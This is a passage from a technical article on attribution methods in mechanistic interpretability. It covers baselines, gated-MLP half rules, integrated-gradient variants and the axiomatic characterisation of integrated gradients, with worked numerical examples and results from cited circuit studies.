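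Suppose the weight from A is 0.4 on the prompt but 0.3 on the comparison prompt, because a head attends less to A's token there. A now contributes 2.0 on the prompt and 1.5 on the comparison prompt, although its activation is 5.0 on both. The target's preactivation on the comparison prompt falls to 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, so the actual change is 2.7. The edges still add up to 2.2, and the missing 0.5 is A's leftover term, 5.0 × (0.4 − 0.3).

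The leftover term can be large for features that are strongly active on both prompts, and these are also the features whose edges a comparison removes. A researcher might then conclude that A has nothing to do with the difference, even though the model reads A more strongly on one prompt than on the other. This may have happened with the banana prompts described earlier, where the difference between "Yes" and "No" lay mainly in which attention heads carried information from the "banana" token.

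The size of the leftover also depends on which prompt supplies the weights. Using the comparison prompt's weights instead gives

a_s w − a⁰_s w⁰ = (a_s − a⁰_s) w⁰ + a_s (w − w⁰)

Suppose B's weight is 0.8 on the prompt and 0.6 on the comparison prompt, where B is off. The first formula gives an edge from B of 1.2 and a leftover of 0. The second gives an edge of 0.9 and a leftover of 0.3. Averaging the two formulas gives an edge of 1.05 and a leftover of 0.15. The total is 1.2 in every case, but nothing in either prompt's frozen graph justifies choosing one division over another.

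Comparison prompts also need matching positions, since a feature at the fifth token of one prompt needs a counterpart in the other. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) note that these comparisons work best when the two texts share all but a few tokens. Building such pairs takes human judgement, and some tasks may have no suitable pairs.

### Experiments on subject–verb agreement

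Subject–verb agreement provides natural pairs of inputs, because changing the number of the subject changes the correct verb. Marks and colleagues used pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Their nodes were the features and reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders. They used attribution patching to estimate how the difference in log probability between the two verb forms would change if each node's activation were replaced with its value on the other input. To make this estimate, they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activations. For tasks without such pairs, such as classifying a biography by profession, they used a baseline of zero instead.

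They then tested the circuits with a different reference value, setting every node outside the circuit to its average. About 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits made of neurons needed around 1,500 nodes in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B to explain half of the behaviour. These scores leave out the first third of each circuit, because the early nodes respond to specific words, and the test sentences contained different words.

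For sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees", the circuits contain features that detect the number of the subject. They also contain features that detect the boundaries of relative clauses, although both sentences in a pair have the same clause. Identical activations would give a score of zero, so these features must be active to different degrees on the singular and plural versions. A feature can therefore receive credit even if it stays active on the comparison prompt.

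*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses both kinds of baseline with Llama 3.1 8B on the same four types of sentence. In the paired setting, the baseline is the sentence with the other subject. In the unpaired setting, the baseline is zero, and the attribution method uses only the original sentence. The researchers selected neurons on 300 pairs and tested them on 40 others.

With pairs, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness. In the unpaired setting, MLP neurons again gave much smaller circuits than the other neuron-based node types, such as MLP outputs, whether the excluded nodes were set to their averages or to zero. The main comparisons between methods therefore did not depend on the baseline. But the tests compared methods within each setting, so they do not show how many of the same neurons the two baselines select.

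In the unpaired setting, the researchers still measure the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, so a neuron that raises "is" and "are" equally gets no credit, even with a zero baseline. A neuron that is always on and raises "is" more than "are" gets credit with a zero baseline, but none when the baseline is a comparison sentence on which it has the same activation.

### Scoring a circuit with its own baseline

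Tests of circuits also depend on a reference value, because the researcher must set everything outside the circuit to something. The usual faithfulness score is the share of the behaviour that remains. In the three-source example, treat the target's preactivation as the behaviour and compare two small circuits:

| Sources in the circuit | Others set to zero | Others set to the comparison prompt | Others set to their averages |
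|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 55% | 93% |
| B and C | 38% | 100% | 86% |

Each score is the circuit's share of the edges calculated with the same baseline. For example, the edges from B and C to the target make up all of the 2.2 measured against the comparison prompt but only 1.2 of the 3.2 measured against zero. A test that uses the same baseline as the attribution will therefore favour the circuit that the attribution selected.

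Mueller and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They scored every edge between heads and MLP layers by multiplying a difference in activation by a gradient, using three baselines. The optimal baseline is a constant that they trained to do as little damage as possible. The first three rows show how far the circuits' behaviour is from the model's, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower is better.

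| Model and task | Average | Optimal constant | Comparison input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Model with a known circuit (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The comparison input does best in the first three rows, but Mueller and colleagues say this is expected because those tests also use comparison inputs to replace the excluded edges. The last row avoids this problem by using a model trained to contain a known circuit, so the score measures how well each method separates true edges from false ones. The comparison input does slightly worse than the other two baselines in that row. This is only one artificial model, but the result is a reason to doubt that the large advantage on GPT-2 comes entirely from finding a better circuit.

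*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports a related failure in some comparisons between circuits of equal size, where the circuit with the better faithfulness score preserves less of the behaviour on a held-out test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists the replacement value as one of six choices in an ablation experiment; another is which token positions to change. The earlier studies it surveys all differ from one another in at least one of these choices.

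A comparison prompt can also make a circuit look more complete than it is. In the example, a circuit without A scores 100% because "removing" A leaves its activation at 5.0. Li and Janson also object that activations from a similar prompt can still supply information the model needs. This problem may also explain why *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports much more complete circuits with mean ablation than with activation patching. The paper still uses mean ablation despite its known drawbacks, including the risk of putting the model in states that do not occur in normal use.

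### How much the replacement value matters

Li and Janson separate two ways in which replacing an activation can harm a model. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts it in a state it never met in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component with the constant that changes the model's predictions least on average over the task:

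a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the altered and the original predictions

They compared this with other replacements on the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, changing one attention head or MLP block at a time.

| Replacement value | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss, median component | Rank correlation with comparison inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
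| Activation on a random input from the task | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Replacing the median component with zero causes about nine times as much loss as replacing it with the optimal constant, and replacing it with its average causes about three times as much. Since all these replacements remove the same information about the input, Li and Janson attribute the extra loss to spoofing. The effect also appears in whole circuits. Their best 1,000-edge circuits had 32% less loss with optimal constants than with comparison inputs, and 62% less than with averages.

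These results may not count against the zero baseline of an attribution graph, because a transcoder feature is off on almost every token, whereas an attention head or MLP block rarely outputs zero. A zero baseline should therefore cause less spoofing for a typical feature. The exceptions are features that are nearly always on, like A, because the rest of the model may never have run without them.

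The replacement value can also matter less than the design of the experiment. *Conditional Co-Ablation* looks for backup heads, which take over when the model loses another head. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating one at a time scored 0.603 with zero as the replacement value, 0.691 with random activations from the task and 0.753 with averages, where chance is 0.5. The paper's own method scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with every replacement value tested.

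Sometimes the choice of baseline makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* studies prompts whose worked examples give every sum as one too high, so that the model learns to add one. Ablating the heads responsible made the model return to ordinary addition, whether the baseline was zero, an average or activations from a prompt with ordinary sums. This agreement is strong evidence that the heads matter for the task, because the result does not depend on how removal is defined. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses a similar check, measuring the effect of the same heads under removal and under patching in both directions.

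### What remains to be measured for transcoder graphs

These experiments use attention heads, MLP layers, neurons and autoencoder features. No study appears to have calculated the edges of the same transcoder graph with zero, an average and a comparison prompt as baselines, and counted how many edges remain after pruning with all three. The comparison prompt would add little computation, because the virtual weights come from the original graph and one more forward pass supplies the new activations.

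The size of the leftover attention term is also unknown. A researcher could calculate it by building graphs for both prompts and comparing the virtual weights of the features the graphs share. If the term is usually small, edges measured against a comparison prompt would explain most of the difference between two prompts. If it is often as large as the edges, the edges would need to be combined with an account of why the attention patterns differ.

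Feature splitting could cause errors that experiments on heads and neurons would not reveal. In the earlier test by Ameisen and colleagues, no feature was active on all twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", so two prompts can share a concept but represent it with different features. Suppose one feature has an activation of 3.0 on the prompt and a near-duplicate has 3.0 on the comparison prompt, both with a virtual weight of 0.5. The first gets an edge of 1.5 and the second −1.5, although the concept's contribution is the same on both prompts. Grouping the features into a supernode would cancel the edges, but the researcher would first have to recognise that both features represent the same concept.

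## Edges between units whose interaction stays nonlinear

Edges between transcoder features are linear only because a transcoder replaces every MLP. Many circuits studies keep the model's own MLPs, so an edge may pass through a nonlinear function.

Interactions between sparse autoencoder features stay nonlinear when there is an MLP between them, because the edges pass through all of its neurons. When the nodes are neurons, the difficulty depends on the model. A GPT-2 neuron applies GELU to one weighted sum, so edges into that sum are linear once attention and normalisation are frozen. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums. A gated neuron therefore has no single preactivation to serve as the endpoint of an edge, and the attribution method must divide credit for the product between the two sums.

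### The half rule for gated MLPs

A neuron in a gated MLP computes

h = SiLU(g) × u, where g = w_g · x and u = w_u · x

Here x is the normalised residual stream, and w_g and w_u are the neuron's two weight vectors. SiLU(g) = g σ(g), where σ is the sigmoid, a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces circuits of these neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with relevance patching (RelP). RelP leaves the forward pass unchanged but treats part of each nonlinear operation as a constant in the backward pass.

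| Operation | Formula | Part held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x_i / √(ε + mean of x²) | the denominator |
| SiLU | g σ(g) | σ(g) |
| Attention | sum over k of A_qk v_k | the attention weights A_qk |

Normalisation and attention are then linear, so activation times gradient satisfies completeness for both. The MLP is not. With σ(g) fixed at a constant s, the neuron computes h = s g u, which is bilinear: it is linear in g if u stays fixed, and linear in u if g stays fixed. Both depend on x, so the gradient has two terms:

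∂h/∂x = s (u w_g + g w_u)

Multiplying by x gives

x · ∂h/∂x = s (u g + g u) = 2h

Activation times gradient therefore assigns a total of twice the neuron's output. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions gives the same result. If multiplying the inputs by c multiplies a function by c^k, then the products of each input and its gradient add up to k times the function. A linear function has k = 1. Here doubling x quadruples h, so k = 2.

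The half rule halves the gradient through the product, which brings the total back to h. Jafari and colleagues implement it by writing a product p as 0.5p plus a frozen copy of 0.5p. This leaves the value of p unchanged but lets only half of its gradient flow back.

Without the rule, each gated MLP on a path doubles the path's attribution, so a path through three counts eight times. Neurons in early layers would look too important compared with neurons near the output.

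For example, suppose source A supplies g = 2 and source B supplies u = 3. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the neuron's output is about 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28.

| Method | Credit of A | Credit of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 6.55 | 5.28 | 11.83 |
| Sigmoid frozen | 5.28 | 5.28 | 10.56 |
| Sigmoid frozen, half rule | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 2.94 | 2.34 | 5.28 |
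| Effect of removing one source | 5.28 | 5.28 | 10.56 |

The half rule and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness but divide the credit differently. Integrated gradients gives A more because a larger g also raises the sigmoid. The half rule gives no credit for that second effect and splits the product evenly. With three or more factors, its split depends on how the network groups them.

Removing either source reduces the output to zero, so each has an individual effect of 5.28. Freezing the sigmoid and leaving the credit unhalved gives each source that full effect, while the half rule gives each source half of it. No method can match both individual effects here and satisfy completeness, because the effects add up to twice the output.

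An edge into a gated neuron also depends on the target's other sources. With the half rule, the edge from a neuron s with activation a_s and output vector d_s is

A(s to t) = ½ a_s σ(g) [u (w_g · J d_s) + g (w_u · J d_s)]

where J is the frozen Jacobian. In a transcoder graph, the virtual weight stays the same if another source changes while J stays fixed. Here a second source can change g or u, and with them the weight of the first source's edge. In the example, A's credit would fall from 2.64 to zero if B were absent.

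### Integrated gradients for internal units

Integrated gradients were designed for a network's inputs, which a researcher can change independently, but hidden units change together when the input changes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares several ways researchers have adapted the method to account for this. Let y be a unit's activation on the prompt, y⁰ its activation at the baseline, and α the position on the path between them.

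**Conductance** moves the network's inputs from the baseline to the prompt and lets the hidden units follow. It weights the gradient at each point by how fast the unit is changing there:

∫ ∂F/∂y × dy/dα dα

**IG-inputs** uses the same path, but averages the gradient first and then multiplies by the unit's total change:

(y − y⁰) × ∫ ∂F/∂y dα

**IG-activations** uses the same formula as IG-inputs but varies only the unit, from y⁰ to y. The rest of its layer and all earlier layers keep the values they have on the prompt. Marks and colleagues introduced this version for autoencoder features.

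The product F = y_1 y_2 shows how the three differ. Suppose y_1 = 2 and y_2 = 3 on the prompt, and both are zero at the baseline. The output then changes by 6.

If both units rise at a constant rate, then y_1 = 2α and y_2 = 3α. The gradient with respect to y_1 is y_2, which averages 1.5, so conductance and IG-inputs each give y_1 a credit of 2 × 1.5 = 3. They also give y_2 a credit of 3. IG-activations holds y_2 at 3 while y_1 rises, which gives y_1 a credit of 2 × 3 = 6. It gives y_2 a credit of 6 in the same way.

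Conductance and IG-inputs give different attributions if a unit changes at an uneven rate along the path. For example, the unit y_1 = ReLU(4α − 2) stays at zero for the first half of the path and then rises to 2.

| Method | Both units rise steadily | y_1 rises only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 3 and 3 | 4.5 and 1.5 |
| IG-inputs | 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 |
| IG-activations | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |

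In the second case, IG-inputs accounts for only 4.5 of the change of 6. It averages the gradient over the whole path, including the first half, where y_1 is constant and y_2 is small. Conductance uses only the gradients from the part of the path where y_1 rises.

| Method | Completeness over a layer | Sensitivity (a) | Sensitivity (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | holds | can fail | holds |
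| IG-inputs | can fail | can fail | holds |
| IG-activations | can fail if units interact | holds | holds |

The table assumes that the output is a continuous function of the layer and depends on the input only through that layer. All three methods satisfy sensitivity (b) because a unit that doesn't affect the output has a zero gradient everywhere. They are implementation invariant once the researcher has fixed the layer's units, since they use only activations and derivatives.

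Conductance can fail sensitivity (a) because a hidden unit's activation may rise and fall along the path. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that conductance is a path method, so it satisfies completeness, but the path may not be monotone. A unit that is inactive at both the baseline and the prompt can be active in between and receive credit. The same problem as in the earlier example, where x_2 fell to zero, rose again and received all the credit, can therefore occur among hidden units even if the network's inputs move in a straight line.

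IG-activations satisfies sensitivity (a) because the integral for a unit equals the change in output when that unit alone goes from y⁰ to y. Activation patching measures the same effect, so IG-activations fails completeness for the same reason that patching effects do. With a finite number of steps, it only approximates that effect, and it omits any jumps in the function.

Marks and colleagues, who average the gradient over ten points, found that a single gradient estimated the patching effect well for most autoencoder features and errors. It underestimated the effect in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, and averaging corrected much of that underestimate. Averaging takes more compute because software cannot process two nodes together if one affects the other. The extra compute grows with the number of points and the depth of the model.

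Conductance has been used less in language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls it arguably the most principled of the three, but notes that recent benchmarks leave it out. Lundstrom and colleagues tested it on the image classifier ResNet-152 by setting units to zero in order of their average conductance. In a convolutional layer, removing the highest-ranked units first destroyed accuracy quickly, while removing the lowest-ranked first preserved accuracy better than a random order. In a layer near the output, the order made little difference.

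### Edges between neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also applies RelP to edges. An edge is the source neuron's activation times the modified derivative of the target neuron's activation. The researchers then convert each edge to an attribution flow, which measures how much of the output passes along it:

flow(s to t) = (A(s to t) / h_t) × R_t

Here h_t is the target's activation and R_t is its credit for the output. If a target has an activation of −2 and a credit of 3, and one source contributes −1.5 to the activation, the flow is (−1.5/−2) × 3 = 2.25. The raw edge is negative, but the source supports the output because it pushes the target further in the direction that helps. Transcoder features are never negative, so their edges don't need this correction for the target's sign. With RelP, R_t is h_t times a modified gradient, so h_t cancels and the flow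 equals the edge times that gradient. This is the same quantity used earlier to divide a feature's credit among its sources.

The derivative can include or exclude paths through other neurons. The edge measures the total effect if gradients flow through the MLPs between source and target, and only the direct effect if gradients are stopped at those MLPs.

Only direct effects can add up to the target's activation. Suppose neuron s contributes 2 to target t directly and another 2 through neuron u. All of u's activation comes from s, and t has no other sources. The direct edges from s and u are each 2, which add up to t's activation of 4. With total effects, the edge from s is 4 and the edge from u is still 2. Their sum is 6 because both edges include the path through u.

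The researchers compared the two kinds of edge on the subject–verb agreement sentences described earlier. They scored the edges between the 1,000 neurons with the most credit and kept the strongest. Direct RelP edges gave better circuits than either total-effect RelP edges or a ten-step version of integrated gradients. They reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges.

The paper describes 100,000 edges as 10% of the candidates, but it also gives the number of candidates as up to 500,000 per example. The second figure matches the number of pairs among 1,000 neurons and would make 100,000 edges 20% of the candidates. The paper also labels the integrated-gradients edges IG-inputs but gives the formula for IG-activations, so it is unclear which version performed worse in the comparison.

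The test also measures edge quality only indirectly. The researchers remove a neuron from the circuit when it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, and then set it to its average value. They do not disable individual edges between the remaining neurons, so a method that connected the right neurons in the wrong way could still score well.

A case study of the Dallas question described earlier gives some further support. Tracing found 257 neurons with high credit, and the researchers selected 23 of them and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' labels.

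### Edges that integrate over a path

The integrated-gradient edges of Bushnaq and colleagues, mentioned earlier, do not need the half rule. If F maps one layer's activations to the next, the edge from unit j to unit i is

A(j to i) = f_j × ∫ ∂F_i/∂z_j dα, with the gradient taken at z = α f

where f is the layer's activation vector. All the sources grow from zero together, so the product y_1 y_2 would give edges of 3 and 3. Conductance also moves units together, but along the path that the network's inputs produce. Here the path is a straight line in the layer's own activation space, so a source that is zero on the prompt always gets zero credit.

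Bushnaq and colleagues treat biases so that F(0) = 0, which means the exact edges into a unit add up to its activation. For the GELUs in GPT-2, however, they approximate the integral with the gradient at α = 1. At a preactivation of 3, the edges into a GELU would then add up to 3.04, compared with an actual output of 3.00. At a preactivation of 1, they would add up to 1.08, compared with 0.84.

The final graph also does not preserve the sums. Each edge's weight is the root mean square of its values across many inputs, so an edge that is 3 on one input and −3 on another has a combined weight of 3. This prevents cancellation, but it removes the sign, and the weights measure interaction strength instead of dividing credit.

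They test edges by removing them. To remove the edge from j to i, they compute unit i with unit j set to zero and compute all other units normally. On GPT-2 Small, they could remove 80 to 95% of the edges before the loss rose by 0.1, which they describe as a relatively large increase. This was only slightly better than the result with principal components, a standard choice of directions that ignores how layers interact. The weak results on language models may come from the choice of units, so they are not strong evidence against integrated edges.

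*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) integrates over an experimental variable instead. Its researchers add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. They call the size of the injection the steering strength, s. For an output measure L, such as the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits, the importance of a feature with activation a is

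(1/ΔL) × ∫ ∂L/∂a × ∂a/∂s ds

where ΔL is the total change in L as the strength rises from zero. This is conductance with s as the only input, divided by the total change. An edge from a feature with activation a to a later one with activation b inserts the derivative between them:

(1/ΔL) × ∫ ∂L/∂b × ∂b/∂a × ∂a/∂s ds

The importances add up to 1 over a complete cut, a set of variables that carries all of the injection's influence on L and in which no variable affects another. One example is the set of all autoencoder features and reconstruction errors for the residual stream at one layer, across all token positions.

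Integration matters in this circuit because injecting a concept suppresses "gate" features that promote the answer "No". In a simplified version, a gate has activation ReLU(2 − s) and L is minus that activation. Raising s from 0 to 4 turns the gate off and raises L from −2 to 0. At s = 4, the gate is inactive and its gradient is zero, so activation times gradient would give it no credit. At s = 0, the gradient of L with respect to s is 1, and extrapolating it over the whole range gives a change of 4, while integrating the gradient gives the correct change of 2. Integrated edges can therefore include the effect of suppressing a feature, which a standard attribution graph of the final state would omit.

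The intermediate points are also states the model can reach, since the researchers can run it at any steering strength. Each strength takes the equivalent of four forward passes, and each source or target for which they compute edges needs further passes.

The attribution results agree with separate interventions. The MLP in layer 45 receives the most consistent credit, and replacing its output with the average from runs without an injection reduced the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer. The graph for "bread" also gives high importance to the gate feature that ranked first in the researchers' earlier analysis. The researchers did not compare these edges with edges computed by simpler methods, so the agreement supports the circuit more than it supports integration as a method.

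### Whether completeness explains the better results

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* justifies the half rule with a completeness proof. RelP with the rule found smaller circuits than IG-activations and needed one backward pass instead of ten. But the proof does not cover the paired experiment, in which about 200 neurons were enough. The proof multiplies the full activation by the halved gradient, which assumes a zero baseline, while the paired score uses the difference between two activations.

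Completeness then fails, for example when the output is the product y_1 y_2. If the activations are (1, 1) on the comparison prompt and (2, 3) on the prompt, the output changes from 1 to 6.

| Where the gradient is taken | Credits without the half rule | Sum | Sum with the half rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the prompt | 3 and 4 | 7 | 3.5 |
| On the comparison prompt | 1 and 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Average of the two | 2 and 3 | 5 | 2.5 |

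The actual change is 5. With the half rule, all three sums are too small, and only the average of the two unhalved gradients gives a complete attribution. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also applies the half rule to activation differences, with the gradient taken on the comparison prompt. RelP beat integrated gradients on the unpaired sentences too, where the baseline is zero and the proof does apply. Since RelP did better in both settings, completeness is unlikely to be the main reason for its advantage.

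The earlier test by Jafari and colleagues, which compared RelP and attribution patching with activation patching, points the same way. GPT-2 has no gated MLPs, so its large improvement on MLP outputs owes nothing to the half rule. Jafari and colleagues list a rule for freezing attention weights among those available for transformers, but they did not apply it to any model in this experiment. Gradients therefore flowed through both the attention weights and the values, which can count the same credit twice. The correlations with activation patching for MLP outputs were:

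| Model | Half rule used | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | no | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Medium | no | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Large | no | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | no | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | no | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | yes | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | yes | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma2-2B | yes | 0.910 | 0.952 |

The largest improvements for MLP outputs are in models without the half rule, so RelP doesn't need the rule to outperform the ordinary gradient. The smaller improvements in gated models don't show that the rule is useless, because attribution patching already did fairly well on two of the three, which left less room for improvement.

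Activation patching is also a poor test of completeness, because its effects do not have to sum to the total change in the output. When y_1 y_2 = 6 and the baseline is zero, patching either unit gives an effect of 6, while a complete method might give each unit 3. If every score were too small by the same factor, the correlation between the scores and the patching effects would not change.

A more likely explanation for the GPT-2 results is that RelP replaces unreliable local slopes with more stable ones. For GELU, the factor Φ(z) is the average slope between 0 and z, whereas the derivative describes only a tiny change around z. Patching makes large changes, so the average slope often predicts their effects better. An error at one layer also affects every earlier score. Freezing the normalisation denominators helps too, because the ordinary gradient through a normalisation step can cancel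 most of a vector's credit. Jafari and colleagues cite large activations and normalisation as the main reasons why attribution patching fails in the residual stream. They did not test the rules one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributes.

The advantage also depends on the units. RelP did slightly worse than attribution patching on the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, at 0.962 against 0.979. On the circuit benchmark MIB, which uses whole attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports these average errors for Llama 3.1, where lower is better:

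| Method | Average error over five tasks |
|---|---|
| RelP | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching | 0.08 |
| IG-inputs | 0.10 |
| IG-activations | 0.16 |

Ordinary attribution patching ties with RelP, and both versions of integrated gradients do worse. More accurate integration might not close the gap, because IG-activations converges to the effect of changing one component at a time, while a circuit test changes many at once.

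For neurons, the choice of unit made a larger difference than the choice of method. With integrated gradients, circuits built from the activations inside the MLP were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of its output vector. The researchers suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each inner activation separately, which favors features that align with individual activations.

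The best support for completeness comes from the comparison of edges. Stopping gradients at intermediate MLPs avoids double counting paths, and the resulting edges gave better circuits. But stopping gradients changes both what the edges add up to and which effect each edge measures, and the test could only detect differences in which neurons remained in the circuit.

No one seems to have published a comparison of RelP with and without the half rule on the same gated model, which would test the rule directly. The rule should matter most when a researcher ranks neurons from different layers together, because the doubling grows with the number of gated MLPs between a neuron and the output. It would matter less within a single layer if most of the neurons' influence passed through similar numbers of later MLPs.

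## Whether the axioms single out one method, and whether to accept them

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, implementation invariance and both sensitivity axioms, but so do many other methods. Researchers have tried to narrow the choice to one method by adding axioms. Several of their proofs had gaps, and the repaired versions need assumptions that are easier to dispute.

### Path methods and three further axioms

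A path method moves the input from the baseline to its actual value along a curve γ(t), with t running from 0 to 1. Each variable receives the change in F that occurs because that variable is moving:

R_i = ∫ ∂F/∂x_i × dγ_i/dt dt, with the gradient taken at γ(t)

Integrated gradients is the path method that follows a straight line from the baseline to the input. An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how much the choice of path can matter. Let F be the smaller of x_1 and x_2, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), so that F rises from 0 to 1.

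| Path | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0 |
| x_1 first, then x_2 | 0 | 1 |
| x_2 first, then x_1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row is the Shapley–Shubik method, or Shapley value, which averages over every order in which the variables could change. All the paths in the table are monotone, meaning no variable reverses direction.

Three more axioms appear in the uniqueness proofs:

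- Linearity: the attributions for aF + bG are a times those for F plus b times those for G.
- Symmetry: if swapping two variables never changes F, and they have equal values at the input and equal values at the baseline, they receive equal credit.
- Affine scale invariance: rescaling or shifting a variable does not change the attributions, provided that the baseline shifts too and the model compensates. Converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius is an example.

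### The origin in cost sharing

These axioms come from economic work on cost sharing. Aumann and Shapley's 1974 work on games with very many small players led to a pricing rule that economists soon applied to telephone bills. If F is the cost of producing several goods and the baseline is zero production, the rule assigns each good a cost equal to its integrated gradient.

*Cost sharing* (Haimanko, 2001) reports that two 1982 papers proved this rule is the only one satisfying five axioms. The axioms require that prices cover the cost exactly, add up when costs add up, and not depend on the units of measurement. A cost function that rises faster must not lead to lower prices, and goods that affect the cost only through their total must have the same price. The proofs cover differentiable cost functions without fixed costs.

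Haimanko extended the result to some functions with kinks, including piecewise linear functions such as ReLU networks. For example, integrated gradients are undefined for max(x, y) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the partial derivatives do not exist where x = y. Haimanko's rule averages over random directions of approach and gives each variable 0.5. But his theorem for piecewise linear functions requires a cost that never falls as production rises, so it does not cover networks whose output can fall as an input rises.

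Other economists looked for all the methods that satisfy the weaker axioms. Friedman (1997), in *Paths in Additive Cost Sharing*, showed that any additive method satisfying the dummy axiom, which is sensitivity (b), is a weighted average of path methods, possibly infinitely many of them. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, gave a direct proof.

Choosing among those averages requires further axioms, some of which conflict. According to *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995), scale invariance plus average-cost pricing for interchangeable goods gives the Aumann–Shapley rule. Scale invariance plus demand monotonicity, under which demanding more never lowers one's share, gives a family of random-order methods that includes Shapley–Shubik. No additive method with the dummy property satisfies all three axioms.

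Integrated gradients must therefore violate demand monotonicity somewhere, and they do in the example above. If x_1 rises from 1 to 4 while x_2 stays at 3, x_2 becomes the smaller number and gets all the credit. The credit for x_1 falls from 1 to 0, even though F never decreases as x_1 increases. Under Shapley–Shubik, the credit for x_1 rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

### The uniqueness claim of 2017 and its counterexamples

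Sundararajan and colleagues first cited Friedman for the claim that path methods are the only ones satisfying implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages of paths, such as Shapley–Shubik, satisfy the same axioms, and called the choice between the two answers in the example above somewhat subjective. They objected to Shapley–Shubik on practical grounds, because it needs far more computation and evaluates the network on mixtures of input and baseline that may not resemble anything in the training data.

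Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found a flaw in the second step. The symmetry axiom applies only when two variables have equal values at both ends of the path, so a method can use the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. They give a formula for such a curve. For F = x_1 x_2, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (0.5, 1), it becomes

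γ_1(t) = 0.25t + 0.25t², γ_2(t) = 0.75t + 0.25t²

The credits are then about 0.27 and 0.23, whereas the straight line gives 0.25 each. Both methods preserve symmetry, because the axiom does not apply when the two inputs differ. Lerma and Lucas say that their paths are always monotone, but for an input of (1, 3) the formula first moves both variables backwards. A smaller curved term would fix this, so the counterexample still holds. They regard the counterexample as artificial and see no reason to use it instead of the straight line.

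They also corrected the proof of completeness. The conditions given earlier for integrated gradients, continuity and differentiability almost everywhere, are not enough. Cantor's staircase function meets both and rises from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the gradient gives 0 instead of 1. Completeness holds if F is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its slope is bounded, and differentiable at almost every point of the path.

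The problem with the first step is more serious. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that Friedman's theorem assumes a cost that never falls as demand rises and shares that are never negative. Neither assumption holds for a network, and without them non-monotone paths also satisfy all four axioms. Take F = x_1 x_2 again, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). A path through (0, 2) and (1, 2) gives x_1 a credit of 2 and x_2 a credit of −1. These sum to 1, as completeness requires, but no average of monotone paths could give a negative credit here, because F never decreases as either variable rises between the baseline and the input. When Lundstrom and colleagues wrote, it was still an open question whether the four axioms limit the choice to averages of paths, monotone or not.

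### A repaired theorem

Lundstrom and colleagues closed the gap with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no variable receive negative credit if F never decreases along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are averages of monotone path methods.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then repaired the second step. Their theorem has these premises:

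1. The model is a feedforward network made of ReLUs and analytic functions (smooth functions that equal their Taylor series locally).
2. The method uses one monotone path for each pair of baseline and input.
3. It satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance.
4. Integrated gradients are defined for the model, baseline and input in question.

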